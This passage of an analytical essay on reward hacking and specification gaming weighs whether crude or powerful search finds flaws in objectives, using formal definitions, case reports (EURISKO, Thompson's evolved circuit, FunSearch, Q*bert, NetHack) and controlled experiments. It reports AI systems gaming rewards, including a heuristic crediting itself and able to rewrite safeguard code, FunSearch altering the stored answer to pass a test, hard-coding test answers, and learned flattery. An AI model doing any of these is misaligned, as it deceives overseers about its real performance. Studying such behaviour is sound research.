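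Local search can therefore find some flaws, while others require planning or insight. Which flaws it can find depends on the search method as well as the flaw, since a larger mutation or a different way of representing the candidates can make a distant flaw reachable in one step.

Gaps also give premise 4a some support. A local search may settle on an exploit because the score climbs steadily towards it, while a higher-scoring intended solution lies across a gap. A better searcher could cross the gap and find the intended solution. But an intricate exploit, of the kind Krakovna and colleagues expect only a very good algorithm to find, may lie across the gap instead. We can't tell from theory alone which situation the classical cases were in.

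### How rare a perfect objective is

So far the flaw has been an assumption. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an objective has no flaw to find. They compare a true reward, which stands for the intended goal, with a proxy, which is the reward the optimizer actually receives. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ be the total rewards that a policy $\pi$ can expect under each. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two available policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

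$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score and makes the real outcome worse. The optimizer's intelligence does not enter the definition.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is unhackable, because no choice of rooms earns more under this proxy while being worth less to the owner.

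That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy, a robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns an average of 0 a day, while one that has a 10% chance each day of cleaning only the attic, and otherwise cleans nothing, earns 0.1. But the owner gets an average of 1 a day from the first robot and 0.1 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the available policies include all those that choose actions with fixed probabilities in each state, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. When policies can be random, these frequencies can vary slightly in every possible direction. If the two rewards weight them differently,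 some small change will raise one reward and lower the other.

Considering only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy does not help, because that set still contains such small variations. It does help to restrict the robot to a finite list of policies. If the policies on the list don't all behave identically, then for any true reward there is at least one unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike.

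The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Its definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. One misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no optimizer would ever find them. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks a policy that washes the dishes above one that solves climate change but leaves them dirty, though the robot is very unlikely to find the second policy while learning to wash dishes.

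This is strong evidence against a version of premise 2 in which careful designers write flawless objectives, but it doesn't show how common the exploits are or how many steps they take. A hackable objective may be safe in practice if its exploits are rare enough or if a search would have to cross wide enough gaps to reach them.

A later definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024), depends on where the search starts. It begins with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition by Skalse and colleagues. A misranked pair no longer counts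 by itself, because the search has to end at a policy that is worse than the base policy.

### Selection without understanding

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "optimization amplification" for the way strong search pushes a system towards its evaluator's blind spots. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper, develops the idea by pointing out that an optimizer needs no representation of the evaluator's mistake, because keeping high-scoring outputs is enough to make outputs that benefit from the mistake common.

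Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible outputs. The evaluator gives its highest score, 1.00, to an output that is worth only 0.10 and that the model produces 0.5% of the time. The most valuable output is worth 0.90 but scores 0.80. Because there are so few outputs, the effect of best-of-$n$ can be calculated exactly:

| Draws | Average score | Average true value | Share of the worst-overrated output |
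|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 99% |

The rows differ only in the number of draws. Light selection more than doubles the true value, because most high-scoring outputs really are better. By a hundred draws, the average output has a lower true value than with no selection, even though the score has kept rising. Experiments on language models have measured similar curves.

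A search can exploit its objective more than another search that moves further from the same starting point. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all truly worth 0, where the evaluator wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can raise the first output's probability to 70%, a divergence of 0.280 nats from the starting point. Another can only raise the second output's probability from 33% to 40%, a divergence of 0.013 nats. The largest overestimate the second method can produce is 0.40, against 0.33 for the first, because the second method moves towards the evaluator's mistake while the first moves away from it.

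The example concerns only how much the evaluator overrates the output, since the true value never changes. It is also limited because Wahi shows that if one method can reach everything another can reach and more, its largest possible overestimate is at least as great. The broader method may still not find the policy that produces this overestimate. A narrow method that happens to search near the flaw may find it sooner than a broad method with the same number of trials.

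The framework bounds how much a given divergence can increase overestimation, but the bound gives little reassurance about heavy selection. If the evaluator's errors span a range of width $M$, a divergence of $d$ nats can change the average overestimate by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. The average can't change by more than $M$ in any case, so if the only information about $d$ is the best-of-$n$ formula, the bound adds no further limit from 20 draws onwards.

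These are mathematical illustrations, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models. The illustrations show that selection can produce gaming without understanding, but not how often it does.

### Cheap trials that can start again

A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object to the size of $n$. Classical search ran millions of trials, each from a clean reset, which let a simple evolutionary method find a scoring bug in the video game Q*bert. The physical world seldom offers such conditions, and a million one-minute trials on one machine would take almost two years.

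Resets matter as much as cost. In the physical world, a failed attempt may break the machine or alert someone who switches it off. Suppose each trial finds the exploit with probability $p$ and ends the search with probability $d$. The search succeeds before it ends with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand and $d$ is one in a hundred, the search has about a 9% chance of finding the exploit. With unlimited resets, it would almost certainly find the exploit eventually.

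This is a good reply where trials are slow, mistakes are hard to undo and people are watching. An optimizer learning to run a power station by experimenting on it, for example, would get very few attempts. However, the reply attributes the classical exploits to the number of trials, not to weak optimizers, so it supports premise 2, about the settings in which advanced AI will work, but not premise 3.

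It also fails wherever software does the scoring, as in simulators. *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 article about Avida, describes how the program's developers left early versions running overnight and found in the morning that a programming bug had led evolution on a strange course.

Simple search can also find flaws in test suites. A coding system can change a program, run the tests and restore the old version if the score falls. If the score is the number of tests passed, writing the expected answer to one test into the program raises the score by one. The system can then improve its score one test at a time without solving the problem. Rewarding it only when every test passes removes these gradual gains, but also removes the partial credit that helps it find an honest solution.

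Learned reward models make trials fast in an area where they used to be slow. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers train language models against it because asking people about every answer would take too long, while an optimizer can query the reward model millions of times. Wang and colleagues explain that a reward model compresses many human concerns into one number, and that heavy optimization can push answers into areas where it had little training data.

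Wahi describes a smaller case from a system in commercial use, where a language model judged explanations. One change to the prompt raised the share it accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

An objective that relies on a proof checker can be flawed even if the checker works correctly, because the statement to be proved may be too weak. Lehre wanted language models to design algorithms that did more than guess at random, and required a formal proof that each algorithm had a state in which it behaved differently from random guessing. An early version of this requirement did not say that the algorithm had to be able to reach that state, so a model could pass by adding a state that the algorithm would never enter.

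The trials also don't have to take place where the exploit causes harm. If a language model learns to flatter because a reward model scores flattery highly, it can go on to flatter real users, who took no part in the search. A trick that depends on a simulator's faulty physics, however, will stop working outside the simulator.

Knowledge can also make up for a shortage of trials. Simon argued that human problem solving consists of "nothing more than varying mixtures of trial and error and selectivity". The selectivity comes partly from feedback during the search, like the clicks of the safe, and partly from experience with similar problems. In the 20-step example, blind search needs $10^{20}$ tries because it gets each step right only one time in ten. An optimizer with enough experience to get each step right half the time needs about a million tries, even with no intermediate signal. If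 it gets each step right nine times in ten, it needs about eight. A shortage of trials therefore protects much better against a classical evolutionary algorithm than against a system that already knows how such flaws usually work.

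## Case reports of search against human designers

Theory does not settle how well the classical optimizers reached high scores in practice. One way to check is to compare a simple search with human experts on the same problem. Three cases come up often: an antenna for a NASA mission, a circuit on a reconfigurable chip and a fleet for a war game. People sometimes cite them as proof that crude search beat human designers. The original papers claim less than that for the antenna and the circuit, and the program that designed the fleet was not especially crude.

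### NASA's ST5 antenna

Space Technology 5 (ST5) was a NASA mission to test new technology on three small satellites. Each was about 54 cm across and had to exchange signals with a 34-metre dish on the ground. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, a chapter written before the launch, lists the antenna's requirements:

- **Gain:** at least 0 dBic at all angles from 40 to 80 degrees off the antenna's axis. At 0 dBic, the circularly polarised signal is as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in every direction.
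- **Reflection:** a standing wave ratio below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency (8,470 MHz) and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency (about 7,209 MHz). With these limits, less than 1% and 4% of the power bounces back at the antenna's connection.
- **Impedance:** 50 ohms at both frequencies.
- **Size:** a mass under 165 g, and a shape that fits in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide.

The mission team also wanted a stronger signal towards the horizon, with 4 dBic (about 2.5 times the ideal antenna's strength) at 90 degrees. The hard part was combining a wide beam with a wide range of frequencies.

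A contractor using conventional methods designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna with four wires wound in a spiral. The evolutionary team ran two algorithms, one that allowed the antenna's arms to branch and one that did not. Each evolved the shape of a single wire arm and placed four copies of it at 90-degree intervals. The team built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. The two evolved antennas performed very similarly, and the chapter describes both as "comparable" to the contractor's antenna.

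Testing real antennas matters because designers often simplify the simulation, for example by treating the metal surface under the antenna as infinite. An evolved antenna that relied on such a simplification would have failed once built.

Evolution had a clearer advantage in labour. The team estimated that the evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the conventional one about five. NASA changed the requirements while the evolved antennas were going through flight tests. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, reports that the algorithms needed only minimal changes and that the team had a new design within weeks. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

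### What counts as human-competitive

The antenna chapter calls its result "human-competitive". John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming (the evolution of programs or designs stored as trees), set out eight criteria for this label with his colleagues. A machine-made result has to meet only one:

1. It matches a previously patented invention, improves on one, or would qualify for a patent today.
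2. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new science.
3. It is at least as good as a result in an archive that an internationally recognised panel of experts maintains.
4. It deserves publication as new science even if nobody cares that a machine produced it.
5. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made a series of improvements.
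6. It is at least as good as a result that its field considered an achievement at the time of its discovery.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
8. It holds its own or wins in a regulated competition against people or programs written by people.

A draw is enough to meet several of these criteria, so a human-competitive result is not necessarily a victory. The criteria also don't cover how many attempts failed or whether the solution is the kind its designers wanted. A program that wins a contest through a loophole meets the eighth criterion. The label therefore comes closer to measuring search power on the given objective than whether the optimizer achieved the intended goal.

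### A circuit evolved on a real chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells and connections software can rearrange. Thompson evolved only a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array, and the configuration of that corner takes 1,800 bits to describe. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

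Thompson provided no clock, which would have made the task easy, and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits. It copied the best one unchanged into each new generation and bred the other 49, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. A computer loaded every candidate onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone. The fitness was

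$$\frac{1}{10}\left|k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the bursts of each tone, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are calibration constants. A circuit scores well if its average output differs strongly between the tones.

Earlier experiments scored circuits only on whether the output was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1, and they failed because this test did not reward small improvements. With both constants set to 1, circuits that just passed the input through to the output gained a little fitness from measurement effects, and evolution got stuck on them. Thompson chose constants that gave these useless circuits a score of zero.

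At the start, the best circuit output a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,800, the only remaining faults were rapid glitches, and the last visible ones disappeared around generation 4,100. The full run of about 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, with roughly 250,000 trials of five seconds each.

Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally restrict how components interact so that they can understand a design on paper, and these restrictions rule out such effects.

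The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved but made errors when the chip was hotter or colder. Moving the best circuit to another region of the same chip reduced its fitness by about 7%, and the population needed 100 more generations to recover perfect performance.

Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon. But he built no conventional circuit for comparison, and he concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". A human engineer would also have tried to make the circuit work on other chips and in a cold room, which the fitness function did not require. The experiment shows that simple search can find designs that the usual methods cannot, but not that it beats an engineer working to the same specification.

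### EURISKO's war fleets

The strongest claim to an outright win comes from Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983). EURISKO was a program for discovering heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, created it and used it to enter a tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship has about 50 design parameters. The battles involve few tactical choices, so the fleet's design largely decides the winner.

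Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated a battle against another version, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these differences into design rules that guided later changes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

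Most human entrants brought around 20 ships with enormous guns. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet using their own mathematical model. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 50 ships while sinking all 20 of the enemy's. It won the 1981 national tournament, although Lenat had never played the game.

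The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with ships that were mostly fast and unarmoured. Johnson reports that, by Lenat's account, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he withdrew.

Lenat describes EURISKO's discoveries as unrealistic loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that no reasonable enemy could hit. If the other ships were losing, they could withdraw for repairs while this one held the line, and then the battle could start again.

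Whether this was specification gaming depends on whose goal we judge it by. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, and the fleet won it. The organisers wanted players to design plausible fleets, so for them the rules were a flawed objective. The program's ignorance of ordinary naval practice may have helped it. Lenat notes that most human designers applied rules that hold in real life, while EURISKO had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looks like.

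Lenat gives himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. After each night's run, he removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he liked. He writes that the program produced all the innovative designs, but that neither of them could have won alone. These percentages are his personal impression, he had an interest in the program's reputation, and no experiment separated the two contributions. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so the best human entrant had found much of the same strategy.

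EURISKO is also better evidence about search with learned guidance than about blind search. In a separate simulation of biological evolution, Lenat found that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics improved the organisms quickly.

EURISKO's scoring system had a loophole too. It rated each heuristic's worth on a scale up to 1,000, and one new heuristic quickly reached 999. Lenat eventually found that when other heuristics made valuable discoveries, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change the program's code, including any safeguard he added, so he had to put part of the code where they could not modify it.

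### Successes and exploits from the same method

Researchers seldom publish stories like this. In *The surprising creativity of digital evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected and checked first-hand accounts from people who work with evolutionary algorithms and artificial life. Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of AI, with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. In some of their cases, a method that could produce impressive solutions also produced exploits.

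Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution on real hardware to look for a circuit that generated a steady 25 kHz wave, but deliberately left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. They rewarded circuits for producing any output signal, for having a frequency close to the target, and for staying steady over a 2-millisecond sampling period. One evolved circuit had nearly perfect fitness but did not oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. Evolution also used unmodelled physics in Thompson's experiment, but there the circuit did the intended task rather than just satisfying a flawed test.

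AlphaStar, a DeepMind system trained by deep reinforcement learning, could challenge top human players at the full game of StarCraft II. Researchers used the same general method to train different agents on a benchmark of smaller battles, rewarding teams of them for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemies' shields grew back. Dharna and colleagues report that the agents learned to leave these enemies alive, let the shields recover and damage them again. This let the agents keep earning reward from the same enemies instead of killing them quickly and earning it once, much like repeatedly hitting the targets in CoastRunners.

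The comparison with AlphaStar shows that deep reinforcement learning can be very effective at this type of game. It does not show that the benchmark agents were strong, because they were different agents with no superhuman result of their own.

A fusion experiment gives a closer comparison because the same controller produced both the success and the unwanted behaviour. A team used deep reinforcement learning to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a reactor that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed physicists who had doubted it was possible. But it used coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team never to do it again.

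The team then took those coils away from the controller and retrained it, and it learned to control the plasma without the strain. The same training method could therefore find an acceptable solution, but the original objective did not favor one. This is evidence against the idea that the first controller misused the coils because its training was too weak to find anything better.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, combines evolutionary search with a language model that writes and changes programs. It helped produce the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound for the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the test easier to pass.

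Novikov says the language models were very simple and had no advanced knowledge of the problem, so he describes the creativity as "a product of hill climbing in the code space". But the models had learned to write code, unlike a classical evolutionary algorithm. FunSearch is evidence that strong search and exploits can occur together, but it doesn't show how much of either came from selection alone.

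### Two anecdotes about better search

An anecdote about NetHack, a dungeon game, suggests that premise 4a is wrong to claim that a better searcher would stop using the exploit. Researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. To help it explore, they also gave it extra rewards for what a language model judged to look like progress.

The reward function recorded a success in 40% of the agent's attempts, far more than expected from earlier methods, but the agent had not gone down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters appear to change shape. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that their agent did because it explored more effectively.

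In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and making tools, a more competent agent had less reason to use a similar shortcut. OpenAI researchers trained a model on videos of human players and then rewarded it for obtaining items. It discovered that clicking on a recipe and quickly closing the inventory made an item appear without being crafted. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it to make anything else.

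A version trained only on the first few minutes of human games did not take this shortcut. The researchers think it understood basic crafting better. Dharna and colleagues infer that an agent able to reach the more valuable tools will abandon the shortcut, because a fake crafting table prevents it from earning later rewards.

The difference fits the condition for premise 4a. In Minecraft, playing properly eventually earns more than the exploit. In NetHack, reaching a real Oracle earned no more than reaching a hallucinated one and was much harder. But neither team set out to test the effect of search power, and the agents had also learned different things beforehand.

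### Who deserves the credit

A sceptic can object that people contributed much of the design and guidance in the successful cases, so we can learn little from the results about the power of the search. The original papers contain plenty of support for this objection. The antenna team chose the four-armed design from past experience. After one fitness test failed, Thompson replaced it with another that rewarded small improvements. Researchers using FunSearch noticed a symmetry in the programs it produced and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which led to the record improvement.

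Whether search works can depend on the representation. When Lenat's program EURISKO changed large pieces of its own code, it usually produced errors. It succeeded when he had divided functions into small, labelled parts, where a change was likely to make sense. He also credits the representation for much of the program's apparent skill at finding rules for Traveller.

But people can build a search space without knowing what is in it. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments at random and added useful arrangements to its set of parts. He expected a limit of nine dimensions of entanglement, a measure of how many matched states the particles can share. A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about and that nobody had used in this setting. He told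 Dharna and colleagues that "none of the co-authors invented the theoretical idea of the paper".

The shared-credit objection also applies to exploits. The StarCraft researchers wrote the reward and chose which actions the agents could take, but they did not create the shield loop deliberately. If human help is a reason to discount an optimizer's successes, it is equally a reason not to blame the optimizer alone for its exploits. The objection does show that most of these cases were not simply machine against human, because a person with a search program was competing with people who had other tools. But it does not show that the search was weak once someone had set it up.

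### What case reports leave out

Researchers told these stories because the results surprised them, and nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened. Dharna and colleagues' 26 anecdotes could have come from a hundred projects or a hundred thousand, so we can't tell from them whether such surprises are common or rare.

Including unreported cases could also raise the estimate. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers often treat a surprising result as an obstacle, fix the bug and run the experiment again. Many exploits therefore never appear in a paper. Calculating a rate would require the number of projects and the number of unreported exploits, and neither is known.

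Successful searches are also reported selectively. A team that evolves an antenna worse than the contractor's has less reason to write about it, and a program that loses a war game in the opening round is soon forgotten. Retellings often leave out weaker results too. EURISKO is famous for its success at Traveller, but Lenat applied it to eight areas. It found no powerful new heuristics for elementary mathematics, and in chip design only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Even these figures cover only one program, in areas its creator chose.

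The two collections sometimes claim more than such evidence supports. After describing two walking robots that learned to move without using their feet, Dharna and colleagues write that creativity and mischief "are the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. The two examples show that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning can find similar tricks, but not how often they do.

A single well-documented case can still refute a claim that something never happens. The fusion controller, for instance, shows that an optimizer can adopt an unwanted solution even though its training method can find a good one. But a case report can't show whether ten times as many trials would have made an exploit more or less likely, because nobody reran the same optimizer on the same objective and changed only the amount of search.

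## Controlled experiments with classical optimizers

A controlled comparison keeps the objective fixed and changes only the optimizer. No classical experiment does this perfectly, and most were designed to measure scores rather than gaming. But researchers have run different search methods on the same games and the same faulty programs, and one team trained weaker and stronger agents on rewards it had deliberately made flawed.

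### A 1970s algorithm on Atari games

If finding exploits required sophisticated search, crude algorithms should find few of them. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried a very basic evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s, on eight Atari games. It trained a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network received the latest screen images and chose a joystick move. Training started from random parameters and repeated three steps:

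1. Make 798 copies of the network and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Let every copy play one game, then rank the copies by score.
3. Move the network towards the 50 best copies, giving the higher-ranked ones more weight.

In symbols, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sigma\sum_{j=1}^{50} w_j\,\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ updates, $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in the copy that ranked $j$th, $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. The best copy counts about 400 times as much as the fiftieth. The update uses only the ranking of the final scores, with no information about which moves earned the points.

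Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks per game, each on 400 processors for 10 hours. A thousand updates take about 800,000 games, which is a lot of search. They compared the results with those of a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI. According to *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), that strategy had matched A3C, a leading reinforcement learning algorithm of the time, on most Atari games, but needed three to ten times as much data. The 1970s method performed about as well as OpenAI's. In 24 paired comparisons, it did significantly better in nine and worse in seven.

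On Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, the old method found two exploits. In the first, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it kept repeating the trick.

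The second exploit used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level. The cubes started to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. The other two networks trained on the game averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

The network could not trigger the bug reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested it 30 times with slightly different starts, and it scored low in 22 of the tests. Its average score was still about 263,000, nearly all of it from the other eight tests.

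Nobody has confirmed the cause. The agent played the version for the Atari 2600 home console, and Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said in the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* that he did not expect the arcade version to behave the same way. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for Atari hobbyists, one member suspected a bug in the console emulator. Another remembered seeing the blinking cubes on a real console but did not know how he had triggered them.

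A third member later suggested, without testing the idea, that an enemy can land one row below the pyramid, where the game keeps writing the enemy's position over the timer that should end the level. If the second member's memory is right, a human player had found the bug by accident and then lost it. The evolution strategy could retain such a discovery because each update moved the network towards the copies that had scored well.

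In this experiment, the cruder algorithm found at least as many exploits as the more elaborate one. None of the three networks that the more elaborate strategy trained on Q\*bert averaged more than 12,775 points, so it probably missed the bug. But this evidence is thin, because if the two methods were equally likely to find the bug, a single discovery in six runs would come from the cruder method half the time.

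The same algorithm did badly in other games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs ended with the agent diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In the driving game Enduro, the agent stayed in the middle of the road, accelerated, and bounced off the cars in front. The algorithm's best networks averaged about 2,850 points in Seaquest and 87 in Enduro, compared with 5,861 and 729 for DQN, the deep reinforcement learning algorithm that made Atari a standard test.

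Chrabaszcz and colleagues think these habits trapped the search because they are easy to reach and score far more than random play. Coming up for air, for example, means giving up shots now in return for more later, so the first steps towards it may lower the score, and local search has difficulty getting past such drops. With identical settings, the algorithm was therefore strong in one game and weak in two others, measured by the games' own scores.

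The two kinds of algorithm may also have had different objectives. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the full game score, whereas some reinforcement learning experiments limit the size of each reward, which makes a large bonus worth much less. They think the full score led their agents to concentrate on valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Alien, for example, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where enemies appear and killed them as they arrived, but it did not react when the invincibility ran out.

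### Evolution strategies on language models

A later experiment suggests that evolution strategies may be less prone to some exploits than reinforcement learning. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to give shorter answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a meaningless string of the right length earned the full reward.

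The experiments used an evolution strategy and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and earned about the same reward, but it did not produce these strings.

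Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. During GRPO training, the model chooses each word or symbol partly at random, which gives it many chances to hit on a single symbol that raises the reward. An evolution strategy scores whole networks with slightly altered parameters, so an exploit adds little to the average score if it disappears when the parameters change. Qiu and colleagues have not yet tested these explanations directly, and they used one model and one task, with four training runs per setting.

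The two methods reached similar scores in different ways, so the result does not fit a simple scale on which stronger optimizers find more exploits. It also does not show that evolution strategies are weak. Qiu and colleagues found that their evolution strategy beat GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle, though *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes this and reports that the evolution strategy did slightly worse than GRPO in most tests.

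### Random search against trained agents

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, included an even simpler method. This was random search, applied to networks with more than four million parameters. On 13 Atari games, it outscored:

- **DQN** on three: Frostbite, Skiing and Venture.
- **A3C** on six: the same three, plus Enduro, Gravitar and Kangaroo.
- **OpenAI's evolution strategy** on three: Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing.

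In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo and earns a large bonus for entering it. One randomly generated network built the igloo, entered it immediately, and then did the same on a harder level, scoring 3,620 points. Random search found this network in under an hour, while DQN averaged 797 points after seven to ten days of training. The network's median score over 200 tests with different starts was 3,170.

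Random search had a billion frames of play, while DQN's published scores came from 200 million. But DQN used about five times as much computation, because it also has to learn from each frame. The A3C scores are hard to compare because they came from games that began at points sampled from human play, whereas the other agents began with a short random delay, as they had in training. The comparison with the evolution strategy is the fairest, since it had the same number of frames and the same kind of start as random search.

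Such and colleagues reported scores and did not count how often any method gamed them. Building an igloo and going inside is what Frostbite's designers wanted, so it is not an exploit. The result shows that a very crude optimizer can have considerable search power in some games.

It could also mean that those games are easy. In 2001, researchers found that random guessing solved some benchmark problems and concluded that the benchmarks were poor tests of difficult skills, as Gan and Isola (2026) recall in *Neural Thickets*. Such and colleagues similarly suggest that some Atari games may be easier than the low scores of leading algorithms imply. Selection still helped in their experiments, where a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutated its 20 best networks beat random search on all 13 games, nine of them by a statistically significant margin.

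In a modern counterpart, Gan and Isola made thousands of copies of trained language models, randomly changed the copies' parameters, and let the 50 best vote on each answer. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO and an evolution strategy, but it needed 50 times as much computation to answer a question. Some of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

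They attribute the result to how common good solutions are. Improvements are so rare around a small model that finding them requires a structured search, but they are common enough around a large one for random guessing to work. The experiments did not measure whether exploits also become more common, but the search needed to find an exploit likewise depends on how common exploits are.

Such and colleagues also tested a case in which the intended solution scores higher than anything else. A simulated robot in a maze earned more reward the smaller its straight-line distance to the goal, so following the reward led it into dead ends. The genetic algorithm, an evolution strategy, DQN and a variant of A3C all failed to reach the goal. A version of the genetic algorithm that ignored the reward and favoured networks whose robot ended up in new places did reach it.

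This result illustrates premise 4a, because a search that explored better found what the designers wanted. The successful algorithm was no more generally capable than the others, and the designers had built the maze so that better exploration would succeed. On Q\*bert, by contrast, exploiting the bug scored far more points than the other networks' ordinary play.

### Flaws that only better searchers reach

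Networks with random weights play a game much better than random button presses do. A fixed network always responds to the same screen in the same way. Such and colleagues suggest that this consistency helps it explore.

*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) compared an agent that pressed buttons at random with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers hid artificial bugs in two games and had several agents play each game 1,000 times. The random agent rarely came across the bugs, partly because it lost so quickly. The trained agents found them more often, including one trained only to play the game. Here, an agent needed some search power to find flaws more than rarely.

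General knowledge of games may have been less important. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper on using trained agents as testers, points out that these agents have "no prior understanding of how a game is intended to be played". Human testers have this understanding, but an agent without it has no reason to prefer the routes that designers expected.

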